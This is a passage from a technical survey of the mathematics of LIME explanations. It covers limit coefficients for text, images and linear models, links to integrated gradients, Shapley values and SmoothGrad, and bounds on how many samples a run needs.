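The rule is the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the sampling. In a long text, drawing s uniformly is almost the same as picking a survival rate at random and keeping each word with that probability. For p = 3, two other words must survive, so the lead is the average of the squared survival rate. The rate averages 1/2 in the samples that matter here, but its variation adds 0.05 to the 0.25 that a fair coin would give.

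At the default bandwidth, the lead for p = 3 is about 0.26 in an image with 60 patches and 0.44 in a text with 30 distinct words. Users also change the sampling rule. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes an image study that kept each patch with probability 0.7. Before any weighting, that probability would give each part of a three-part rule a coefficient of 0.49.

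Mardaoui and Garreau tested their formula on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients clustered around the formula's predictions of about 0.56 for "food" and about 0.20 for each of the other two words. It is sensible that "food" ranks first, since it is enough on its own. But the review contains all three words, so deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, and the coefficients instead describe what happens in samples that lack many words.

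The bandwidth can change the sign of a coefficient for text, as it can for tables. For one review, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

### Words that the model never uses

Default tabular LIME gives a coefficient of zero to any feature that f ignores (the dummy property). Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME for text has this property, and a three-word example shows that it does not.

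Let f = z₁z₂, so the model ignores the third word, and give all samples equal weight. LIME deletes one, two or three words with probability 1/3 each. f is 1 only if LIME deletes the third word and nothing else, which has probability 1/9. With three words, the z_j are uncorrelated, so the coefficient of the third word is the average of f with the word minus the average without it. The first average is 0 and the second is (1/9)/(2/3) = 1/6, so LIME gives the ignored word a coefficient of −1/6.

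With d words, the same calculation gives −1/(d(d − 1)), or about −0.001 for 30 words, so the effect is negligible in a text of ordinary length. It arises because LIME deletes at least one word from every random sample. If LIME could also delete zero words, with the same probability as any other number, the unused word's coefficient would be exactly zero when the samples are weighted equally. For images, the dummy property holds exactly at a wide bandwidth, but at smaller bandwidths the weights can introduce a slight error.

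The package's feature selection has a larger effect on text. Refitting on the ten largest coefficients leaves the limit unchanged in tables, but words are correlated, so the ten that LIME keeps take over part of the effect of those it drops. If f is the share of a text's 30 words left in a sample, each word has a limit coefficient of 0.033 in the full fit, while each of the ten kept words gets about 0.078 after refitting at the default bandwidth. Mardaoui and Garreau don't analyze feature selection, so their formula doesn't give the coefficients that a default run displays for a long text. Image LIME avoids this problem because it returns all coefficients by default.

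### Linear models

For images, let f be a weighted sum of pixel values, with slope λ_u for pixel u. If ξ_u is the pixel's value in the original image and r_u its value in the replacement, then

β_j = sum of λ_u(ξ_u − r_u) over the pixels u in patch j.

This is exact at every bandwidth. Switching patch j on changes the output by this amount whichever other patches are on, so the surrogate can match f exactly. The intercept is the output for the fully replaced image, and adding all the coefficients to it gives f(ξ). Linear models therefore satisfy completeness here, but not with tabular LIME's bins.

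Garreau and Mardaoui describe the limit as depending "only on the model and the example to explain". Their own formula contains two more ingredients, the patches and the replacement. Take a patch of 100 pixels, each with brightness 0.9 and slope 0.01:

| Replacement | Coefficient of the patch |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.4 |
| White (1) | −0.1 |
| The patch's own mean (default) | 0 |

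The last row is zero because the differences between a patch's pixels and their mean add up to zero. A model that measures the average brightness of a greyscale picture would therefore get a coefficient of zero for every patch under the default settings, even though every pixel affects its output.

Linear text models are harder to analyse because they usually take TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) values as input instead of the 0/1 word variables. A word's TF-IDF value is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by a factor that is larger for words that appear in fewer documents. Mardaoui and Garreau analyse a version that then rescales all the values to make their squares add up to 1, so deleting one word raises the values of all the others.

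For a wide bandwidth, they derive the approximation

β_j ≈ 1.36 × slope of word j × TF-IDF value of word j.

In 100 runs on a Yelp review, LIME's coefficients fitted this well even at the default bandwidth, which surprised the researchers. Two errors probably cancel each other. The derivation replaces the average of a curved function with the function of the average, which makes the constant too small. For a long text whose words have similar TF-IDF values, the wide-bandwidth constant is 1.6. The default bandwidth lowers it to about 1.31.

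The approximation also holds only if the positive and negative slopes roughly balance. If 30 words all have the same slope and the same TF-IDF value, f is proportional to the square root of the number of words left. At the default bandwidth, each coefficient is only about 0.65 × slope × TF-IDF value, because the presence of each word lowers the TF-IDF values of the rest. Mardaoui and Garreau drew their slopes at random from a Gaussian, so the slopes roughly balanced in their tests.

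### Patches that resemble their replacement

A patch can matter to a model and still get a coefficient of zero if LIME replaces it with something the model treats the same way. One example is Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold. If LIME blacks out a patch containing part of the shape, the output becomes 0, so the patch is one of p parts that must all be present for the detector to output 1. If LIME instead fills the patch with its mean colour, and that colour is above the threshold, the output stays 1. When the shape lies entirely within evenly bright patches, this happens for every sample, so all the coefficients are zero.

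The same thing can happen with real photographs. Garreau's 2022 talk on the image analysis shows LIME missing the plaster in a photograph that the network InceptionV3 labels "Band Aid". Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight replacement colours on a picture of this class, including black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. None made the plaster the most important patch. They point out that the outline of a painted-over patch can reveal what was there.

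Their remedy, LILI, fills the gaps with a neural network trained to complete pictures. It also widens each gap by a few pixels, because the network can redraw the missing object from leftover edges. LILI did pick out the plaster. On 100 ImageNet photographs, it also scored better than LIME on a measure that crops the picture to the highlighted region and checks whether the model still recognises it. Lower scores are better, and LILI averaged −1.82 at the best of four gap widths, against −1.63 for LIME. Scores varied between photographs by much more than this difference, so the evidence for a general improvement is modest.

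Repeated runs of LILI agreed with each other slightly less than repeated runs of LIME did (0.85 against 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because the filling for one gap depends on which other patches are missing. The convergence theorem still applies if the filling network always gives the same result for the same gaps, since the proof requires only a fixed output for each pattern of missing patches. But the limit then depends on the filling network as well as on f.

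### How the cuts enter the answer

If LIME paints patches black and a shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, at every bandwidth. If the shape spans two patches, each gets about 0.5, even if one contains only a single pixel of the shape. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed that the coefficient halves on handwritten digits, in five runs of 1,000 samples each.

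The total credit also shrinks as a shape is divided into more patches. Four patches that share a shape get 1/8 each, or 1/2 in total, while ten get about 0.002 each, or about 0.02 in total. A fine segmentation can therefore give almost no credit to an object that the model needs in full. For linear models with a fixed replacement colour, by contrast, cutting a patch in two splits its coefficient between the two pieces.

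*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) measured how segmentation affects LIME's explanations of a network that sorts scanned documents into classes such as invoices and budgets. With the model and the other LIME settings fixed, it compared the package's default algorithm, quickshift, with simple grids and with boxes around lines of text. The rank correlation between runs was 0.43 with quickshift, 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with a 4×4 grid.

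Much of this difference may come from the number of patches, since LIME estimates only 16 coefficients on a 4×4 grid. When Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement fell steadily from 0.88 to 0.62, so high agreement on a coarse grid doesn't show that its patches are the right ones.

They also tested whether the highlighted regions affect the model. When they revealed regions on a blank page, most important first, text boxes scored 0.76 and quickshift 0.08, where higher is better. Removing regions from the full page gave a less clear result, with quickshift doing worse than text boxes but better than the 4×4 grid. The text boxes also showed that the model relied on identification codes printed on the documents. Quickshift often obscured this.

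### Integrated gradients

The formula for linear models led Garreau and Mardaoui to compare LIME with integrated gradients, an explanation method for models that have derivatives. It starts from a baseline image and fades it gradually into the original. For each pixel, it averages the slope of f along the way and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change:

IG_u = (ξ_u − r_u) × average of ∂f/∂x_u on the straight line from r to ξ.

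If we replace f with a linear function that has these average slopes, and use LIME's replacement image as the baseline, then by the linear formula LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum of the integrated gradients IG_u over the patch's pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui average the slope along the line from the baseline to the original image because the slope at the original image alone can be close to zero when a network is very confident.

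To test this on real networks, they explained the top predicted class of 1,000 small pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 larger photographs from an image-recognition contest. They computed integrated gradients in 20 steps and used LIME's default settings, except that they segmented the small pictures into larger patches. They then took the five patches with the highest positive scores under each method and measured the overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

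| Network | Pictures | Overlap, top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2, 88 layers | contest photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121, 121 layers | contest photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3, 159 layers | contest photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared patches out of five. Two random lists from 60 patches would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods are clearly related even for InceptionV3. We would expect the decline with depth if deeper networks are further from linear. The jump between the two sets of pictures is harder to interpret, because the number of patches probably changed along with the networks. The comparison also covers only the ranking of patches, and Garreau and Mardaoui note that the coefficients were quite different.

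The two methods query the model on different inputs. Integrated gradients fades all the patches together, while LIME removes about half of them completely. If f is the product of the relative brightness of three patches and the baseline is black, integrated gradients gives each patch 1/3, and LIME with a wide bandwidth gives each 1/4.

The link between LIME and integrated gradients fails for tree models. The output of a tree or a random forest is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients returns zero for every pixel. LIME compares outputs on either side of the jumps and can return large coefficients. The same happens with a shape detector, because it also uses thresholds.

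Garreau and Mardaoui's comparison doesn't show whether LIME or integrated gradients is better when the two disagree. *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) compared them on transformer-based text classifiers. Removing the words LIME ranked highly changed the predicted probabilities more than removing those integrated gradients ranked highly. This test favours LIME somewhat, because LIME itself removes words to decide which ones matter.

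### A formula for a small transformer

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived an approximate limit for a text classifier with a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each word counts. In their version of LIME, a removed word leaves a placeholder for "unknown word" in its position. Each word's contribution to the output is its attention weight times a value that the model computes for the word. For long texts, they found that the coefficient is proportional to

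(contribution of the word) − (contribution of the placeholder in the same position).

A word that the model treats like the placeholder therefore gets a coefficient near zero, as does a patch that resembles its replacement colour. Lopardo and colleagues advise choosing the placeholder carefully. *LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes probing models with fluent alternatives instead of broken text.

The published formula multiplies the difference by 3/2, which can't be right for every such model. If the model gives all positions equal attention, its output is exactly linear in the 0/1 word variables, so the surrogate matches it and the coefficient equals the difference itself. Lopardo and colleagues still report a good match between their formula and LIME's output on film-review-style sentiment data. A common factor also doesn't change the ranking of the words.

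They have no such formula for transformers with several layers, where the approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. The explanations of a deep transformer still converge, because Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem requires only that the model's output be bounded. But without a formula for the limit, nobody can calculate from the model's parameters which words the explanations will highlight.

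## Gradients and Shapley values as limits of the same regression, 2017–2022

The convergence argument for tables, text and images works for almost any sampling rule and any positive weights. The limit depends on both, and some limits are quantities that mathematicians knew long before LIME. With one set of weights, the regression returns Shapley values, which come from game theory. With Gaussian noise in place of bins or deletions, it returns an average of the model's derivatives.

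### Weights that give Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a model, let f(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. Start with no features and add them one at a time in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins, over all possible orders:

φ_j = Σ_S [s!(d − s − 1)!/d!] · (f(S with j) − f(S)),

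where the sum runs over all sets S that lack j, and s is the number of features in S. In any one order, the changes add up to the difference between the full and the empty input. Shapley values therefore satisfy completeness, with the output for the empty input as the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression can compute these values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the penalty and gives a sample that keeps s of the d features the weight

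π(s) = (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of d. The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = d, so the surrogate must match f exactly on the empty and the full input. In practice, the software imposes these two matches as constraints.

A short argument shows why the coefficients are Shapley values:

1. The constraints make the coefficients add up to f(full) − f(empty), and so do the Shapley values. It is therefore enough to show that the differences between features agree.
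2. As in LIME for text and images, β_j − β_k is the weighted average of f over samples that keep j and remove k, minus the same average with j and k swapped. There are C(d − 2, s − 1) samples of size s that keep j and remove k. Multiplying this number by π(s) gives 1/d for every s, so all sizes count equally.
3. In φ_j − φ_k, the sets that contain both features or neither cancel. The sets of size s that contain j but not k have a combined weight of 1/(d − 1), which is again the same for every size.

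Lundberg and Lee's proof lets the two end weights grow without bound and assumes that the best coefficients then approach those for infinite weights. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, points out that this assumption needs proof, and avoids it by using the constraints to eliminate two unknowns.

With many features, there are too many combinations (2^d) to query the model on all of them. Van Batenburg estimates that computing one exact Shapley value for an image would take at least 300 years, while the regression approximated the whole explanation in about ten minutes. Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations at random, as LIME does, so its results also vary between runs. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, used the law of large numbers to show that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of samples grows,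 for any bounded f.

### One model, four explanations

The function f = z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ is 2 when all three features are present, 1 when only the third is missing, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values divide each product equally among its features, so the first two features get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 each and the third gets 1/3.

For LIME, use the sampling rule for images, which keeps each feature with probability 1/2. The limits without a penalty are:

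| Weights | Features 1 and 2, each | Feature 3 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| LIME, default image bandwidth | 1.32 | 0.55 | 3.19 |
| LIME, bandwidth approaching 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Only the Kernel SHAP coefficients add up to the model's actual change of 2. The coefficients in the last row are those of occlusion, an explanation method that scores each feature by the drop in output from deleting it alone. These drops add up to 5 because deleting either feature 1 or feature 2 removes both products.

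The first two rows differ by 1/12 for every feature. With three features, Kernel SHAP weights all samples equally except the full and empty ones, so the differences between features match those of equal-weight LIME. The gap is much wider for larger interactions. If f is 1 only when ten particular patches are all present, each patch has a Shapley value of 0.1 but an equal-weight LIME coefficient of about 0.002.

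Kernel SHAP's weights don't measure closeness to the instance. With ten features, a sample that keeps one of them gets the same weight as a sample that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a sample that keeps five. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues) accordingly distinguishes methods that approximate a model in a neighbourhood from methods that divide its output among features.

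### What the axioms leave open

Lundberg and Lee say that LIME chooses its weights, loss and penalty heuristically. They derive theirs from three requirements. The attributions must satisfy completeness, which they call local accuracy. A feature absent from the instance must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its attribution must not fall. They say that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

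Van Batenburg shows that the three requirements single out Shapley values only with a fourth, symmetry, under which two features with identical effects must get equal attributions. For example, a rule that adds the features in alphabetical order and credits each with the change it causes meets the first three requirements, but its attributions depend on the features' names. Symmetry is easy to accept, so the correction does little to weaken the case for Shapley values.

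But the axioms don't determine what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set S as the average of f over inputs that share the instance's values in S, which accounts for correlations in the data. They then treat the features as independent to make the calculation practical, which can change the answer. Suppose f(x) = x₁, x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and average zero, and both are 1 in the instance. Under the original definition, each feature gets 1/2 because knowing x₂ reveals x₁, whereas assuming independence gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

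Shapley values need no bandwidth, but they depend on a replacement rule, as LIME does for images. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP doesn't use bins, so it avoids the cancellations that bins cause in tabular LIME.

### Gaussian noise and average gradients

Derivatives appear as the limit when the surrogate uses the input values themselves. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a version of LIME that they call C-LIME, for "continuous". It assumes that:

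- all features are continuous, and LIME does not bin them
- the samples come from a Gaussian centred on the instance ξ, with standard deviation σ in every column
- every sample has the same weight
- the surrogate is linear in x, with no penalty.

Agarwal and colleagues compared it with SmoothGrad, which requires the model's derivatives. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the instance many times, computes the gradient of f at each noisy copy and averages the results. They proved that the two methods have the same limit.

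With a single feature, the proof takes a few lines. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x, which is σ². The Gaussian density p satisfies p′(x) = −(x − ξ)p(x)/σ². Integrating by parts therefore gives

E[(x − ξ)f(x)] = −σ² ∫ f(x)p′(x) dx = σ² ∫ f′(x)p(x) dx = σ² E[f′(x)].

The left side is the covariance. Dividing it by σ² gives the slope, E[f′(x)], which is SmoothGrad's limit. This identity is Stein's lemma, and it extends to any number of features.

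For a linear model, C-LIME's limit equals the model's slopes for any σ, unlike the limit of default tabular LIME. A user can get close to C-LIME in the LIME package by switching binning off and sampling around the instance. The package still applies its Gaussian weights, but these only narrow the Gaussian sampling distribution, so the limit is still an average gradient.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem too broadly. They require only that the derivative exist almost everywhere and have a finite average, but integration by parts also works only if f has no jumps. If f is 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise, with ξ = 0 and σ = 1, the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while C-LIME's slope approaches 0.40. The equivalence therefore fails for decision trees and random forests.

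The explanation still depends on the setting σ. For f(x) = x³ − x and ξ = 0, the limit is 3σ² − 1, which is −0.25 at σ = 0.5 and +2 at σ = 1. As σ approaches zero, it approaches −1, the derivative of f at ξ.

### Stability and sample size

Without bins, the explanation no longer jumps as the instance moves. If the gradient of f never exceeds G in length, Agarwal and colleagues' second theorem bounds the change in the limit explanation by Gt/(2σ) when the instance moves a distance t. This bound is too small, because the proof loses a factor of 2 when comparing two Gaussians. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1, and the limit near zero changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ, above the theorem's maximum of 0.5/σ. The correct bound is √(2/π)·Gt/σ, or about 0.8Gt/σ. More noise still makes the explanation less sensitive to the input, whatever the number of features.

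For a model with outputs between −1 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues also bound the number of samples that C-LIME needs. To bring a run within ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ C · d ln(d/δ) / m²,

where C is an unspecified constant and m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖ξ‖, ‖ξ‖ and 1/σ². The dependence on ε is the same as in the January 2020 theorem, but the required n no longer grows exponentially with d.

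The proof, however, is for a fit without an intercept. For the constant model f = 1 with ξ = 1 and σ = 1, the slope of that fit approaches 1/2, whereas C-LIME's approaches 0. Measuring x relative to the instance ξ would remove the discrepancy, but ‖ξ‖ would then be zero and the printed bound on the number of samples would be infinite. Ordinary regression theory suggests that on the order of d/(εσ)² samples should be enough.

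SmoothGrad's bound, a constant times (G/ε)² ln(d/δ), doesn't have this problem. It also has no factor of d outside the logarithm, because each gradient provides information about all the features.

In experiments, Agarwal and colleagues explained small neural networks trained on simulated, company bankruptcy and online shopping data. The distance between C-LIME's and SmoothGrad's explanations fell with more samples and was already small at about 100. With less noise, the methods agreed after fewer samples, although the C-LIME bound grows as σ approaches zero. We should expect this faster agreement for smooth networks because they are nearly linear over a small neighbourhood, so the surrogate has little error to average out.

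### Eight methods and a theorem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight explanation methods into one framework. Each method approximates the model f with the linear surrogate g that minimises the average loss over a neighbourhood of the instance. The loss compares either the outputs of f and g or their gradients.

| Method | Samples around ξ | What g must match |
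|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | ξ plus Gaussian noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | ξ plus Gaussian noise | gradients |
| Plain gradient | ξ plus vanishing noise | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | ξ times a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × input | ξ times a random number just below 1 | gradients |
| LIME | features switched off, exponential weights | outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | features switched off, Shapley weights | outputs |
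| Occlusion | one feature switched off at a time | change in output |

The table omits default tabular LIME. Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same inputs, so by their definition, fitting a surrogate on 0/1 variables to a model of continuous inputs isn't true function approximation.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns an explanation that is good in one neighbourhood. Let ℓ(f, g, x) be the loss at an input x, which is zero only where f and g agree, and let 𝒢 be the set of allowed surrogates. Define

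dist(f, 𝒢) = min over g in 𝒢 of (max over all inputs x of ℓ(f, g, x)).

The distance dist(f, 𝒢) is the smallest maximum error that any surrogate in 𝒢 can achieve when approximating f. By the theorem, if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁ of ξ, there is another neighbourhood Z₂ in which its maximum loss is at least dist(f, 𝒢).

In the proof, Z₂ is the straight line from ξ to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss of g* on this line is therefore its largest loss anywhere, which can't be smaller than the best surrogate's largest loss.

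For f = z₁z₂, dist(f, 𝒢) is 1/16 under squared error, so every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four combinations of the two features. LIME's surrogate is off by exactly 0.25 for all four in the equal-weight limit. In the small-bandwidth limit, it is exact for three and off by 1 for the fourth.

Despite its name, the theorem doesn't show that two sensible neighbourhoods must give different explanations, because Z₂ may extend to distant parts of the input space, where a local explanation isn't expected to work. The sign changes found in tabular LIME at different bandwidths are better evidence that the choice of neighbourhood matters. If f is itself linear, dist(f, 𝒢) is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

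Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by testing whether a method can recover f when f belongs to 𝒢. For a linear model of continuous inputs, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass because they return the slopes. The other five fail because they return each slope times the feature's value, although that product correctly measures how much the output changes if the feature is set to zero. For 0/1 inputs, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. The test can't be used to choose a bandwidth, since C-LIME passes at every σ.

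Han and colleagues also tried the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as unimportant and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and the other methods that shrink or remove features did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Such a test therefore favours methods that alter features in the same way as the test.

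### Does the model determine the explanation?

One reading of these results is that LIME is a family of well-defined functions of the model, one for each choice of settings, because fixing the settings determines the limit. Two explanations with opposite signs then don't contradict each other if they describe different neighbourhoods, but users must report their settings. Han and colleagues similarly say that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood.

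On the opposing reading, the model determines its explanation only if there is a principled reason for the settings. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the model did with their application. If the sign of the coefficient for "income" depends on a default bandwidth that nobody has justified, reporting the bandwidth makes the result reproducible but doesn't tell the applicant which sign to believe. Lundberg and Lee's complaint about heuristic choices lends some support to this reading.

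Both sides can accept every convergence theorem and still disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. If reporting the settings is enough, a user can try many bandwidths and publish the most convenient result. Hardly any method qualifies if the explanation must depend only on the model and the instance, since Shapley values require a replacement rule and SmoothGrad requires a noise level. The plain gradient requires neither, but it is zero almost everywhere for a decision tree.

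Even for smooth models, a gradient may reveal very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who knows only that f is a polynomial of unknown degree. For any finite set of other inputs and any classes assigned to them, some polynomial produces those classes and has the same value and gradient as f at the instance, so the explanation rules out nothing about the model's decisions on those inputs. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the gradient is bounded and changes smoothly. A method without settings may therefore still need assumptions about f before its output is useful.

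Other later work makes the neighbourhood part of the explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* defines a local explanation as a region around the instance paired with a simple model meant to approximate f there. LIME supplies the simple model but leaves the region implicit, so its user can't tell where the approximation is supposed to hold. *GLIME* has the user choose a sampling distribution around the instance, such as a Laplace or uniform one, instead of drawing distant samples and giving them small weights. Both proposals make the choice of neighbourhood explicit, but neither provides a way to determine which region is right.

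Some questions cannot be answered by any method in this family. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the example of a sensor that records a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + e, and a second that records only the noise, x₂ = e. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly. C-LIME gives x₂ a coefficient of −1 at every bandwidth σ, although x₂ on its own carries no information about the signal. The coefficient correctly describes the model, which subtracts x₂, but it would mislead a doctor who wants to know which sensor picks up the disease. The paper's remedy uses the training data to estimate how each feature varies with the surrogate's output near the instance. In this example, it would give x₂ a value of zero if s and e are independent and the neighbourhood is wide.

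## How close one run comes to the limit, 2021–2026

A user sees the coefficients from a run with a few thousand samples, not the limit explanation. The convergence theorems for tables, text and images each give a sample size that is enough to bring a run within a chosen distance of the limit, but these sample sizes are enormous.

### The proved bounds

Suppose the model's output never exceeds 1 in size. For default tabular LIME, the theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg then requires

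n ≥ 2¹⁵ · d⁷p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · ln(8d/η) / (c^(4d) ε²),

where ε is the allowed distance from the limit, η is the allowed probability of exceeding it, and c is the average weight factor of one column. The theorem also contains a second condition, which is weaker for the values used here. With an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and the code's default bandwidths, the bounds come to:

| Data | Example | Sufficient samples | Package default |
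|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 10 columns, 4 bins each | 3 × 10²⁰ | 5,000 |
| Text | 30 distinct words | 5 × 10⁸⁵ | 5,000 |
| Images | 60 patches | 2 × 10⁴³ | 1,000 |

The rows for text and images omit numerical constants, as do the published statements. At a million queries a second, the run for tabular data would take about ten million years.

For tables, the size of the bound depends little on the bandwidth and comes mostly from the factors 2¹⁵p⁸, which is about two billion, and d⁷, which is ten million. For text and images, the bandwidth ν accounts for most of the bound's size. At ν = 0.25, the factor e^(10/ν²) in Mardaoui and Garreau's text bound is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹, and the factor e^(4/ν²) in Garreau and Mardaoui's image bound is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Both are powers of e⁸, the ratio between the largest and smallest possible weights. But the smallest weight, e⁻⁸, occurs only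 when every word or patch is missing, while a typical image sample has a weight of about 0.5.

Mardaoui and Garreau concede that the number of samples, n, might have to be "unreasonably large" for long texts or small bandwidths. Garreau and von Luxburg call their theorem satisfactory for studying LIME in normal use. It shows that a limit exists and identifies it, but gives no practical guidance on how many samples to draw.

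### Where the noise comes from

Runs settle far sooner than the bounds suggest, because the bounds are sufficient and not necessary. To estimate the real error, let r be the misfit at a sample, meaning the model's output minus the limit surrogate's prediction. Without a penalty, the error of a run is exactly

β̂ₙ − β^f = Σ̂⁻¹ · avg(π r z),

where z starts with a 1 for the intercept. This follows from subtracting Σ̂β^f from both sides of Σ̂β̂ₙ = Γ̂, the equations that determine a run. The average on the right has an expected value of zero, since that is the condition for β^f to minimise the expected error. Its typical size therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

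Without a ridge penalty, all the sampling noise comes from the misfit r. If f is linear in the interpretable features, r is zero for every sample, which is why even a small run returned the exact limit for f = 2z₁ + z₂. A ridge penalty adds a little noise because it shrinks the coefficients by slightly different amounts in each run. Explanations of a linear model on tabular data are also noisy if LIME bins the columns, because the surrogate then can't match the model.

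The formula also gives a rule of thumb. Suppose that the features switch on and off independently, the weights are fairly even and the misfit is about equally large everywhere. The standard error of a coefficient is then roughly

s / √(n q(1 − q)),

where s is the typical misfit and q is the probability that the feature is on. For the ten-column table at default settings, this is s/31. A surrogate that typically misses f by 0.3 would give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.01, and about 900 samples would bring the ten coefficients, taken together, within 0.1 of the limit with 95% probability. Even with s = 1, the largest typical misfit possible here, about 9,500 samples would be enough.

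For images, q is about 1/2, so the standard error is about 2s/√n. If a shape detector needs two patches, the surrogate is off by 0.25 for every combination of them, so s is 0.25 and the standard error with 1,000 samples is about 0.016. This is small compared with the limit coefficients of 0.5, which explains why Garreau and Mardaoui's runs matched their formula closely despite the bound.

The appendix of *GLIME*, which adapts their proof, shows why such bounds are so loose. It bounds the errors of Σ̂ and Γ̂ separately, multiplies each by a worst-case factor for inverting Σ, and adds the results. In an actual run, both errors come from the same samples and largely cancel. The bound adds them even for a model that is linear in the interpretable features, where they cancel completely.

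More samples do cost time, and Knab and colleagues accordingly warn that stability and efficiency can pull against each other.

Sampling is sometimes unnecessary. A text with four distinct words has only 16 versions, including the original, so the default of 5,000 samples queries the model on the same few texts repeatedly. A program could instead run the model once on each version, weight each output by π times the probability that the sampling rule produces that version, and obtain the limit with no sampling noise. Ten image patches have 1,024 combinations, about as many as the default number of image samples, while a 4×4 grid of patches has 65,536. Sixty patches have about 10¹⁸, which is too many to enumerate. Enumeration also doesn't work directly for binned tables, because the model's output depends on where in each bin the sample lies.

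### Tiny weights and the penalty

The rule of thumb assumes that the penalty is negligible. If the features are independent, the penalty multiplies each coefficient by about

V / (V + λ), with V = (combined weight of the samples) × q(1 − q).

At the default settings, 1,000 image samples have a combined weight of about 500, so a penalty of 1 shrinks the coefficients by about 0.8%. Garreau and von Luxburg also tried a penalty of 1,000 on 5,000 tabular samples with a wide bandwidth. The formula predicts that this penalty will roughly halve the coefficients, and their plot shows clear shrinkage.

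*GLIME* attributes LIME's instability on images to the penalty. In its analysis, a sample with k missing patches has weight exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.25, a sample with one missing patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. If the image is divided into 20 patches, a typical sample lacks ten and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two samples in 100,000 lack one patch or none, so a run of 1,000 random samples has about a 2% chance of including any of these.

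These weights are negligible compared with the penalty and the unaltered image's weight of 1, so the coefficients are almost zero. Their small remaining values come mainly from the random sample with the fewest missing patches. Each patch missing from that sample gets the same tiny coefficient and the others get practically nothing, so the top of the list reflects which patches that one sample happened to lack.

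On 100 ImageNet photographs, *GLIME* compared the top 20 patches across ten seeds using the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets. LIME scored about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the penalty raised the score slightly, and weighting all samples equally raised it more. When nearly all the sample weights are zero, the regression has too little information to determine its coefficients, with or without a penalty.

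However, these tests replaced the package's default cosine distance with Euclidean distance, as the appendix of *GLIME* states. Under the default distance, a half-masked image has a weight of about 0.5 rather than 10⁻⁷⁰. The diagnosis is therefore right for small bandwidths and Euclidean distance, but it doesn't explain why runs disagree at the default image settings.

### Moving the weights into the sampling rule

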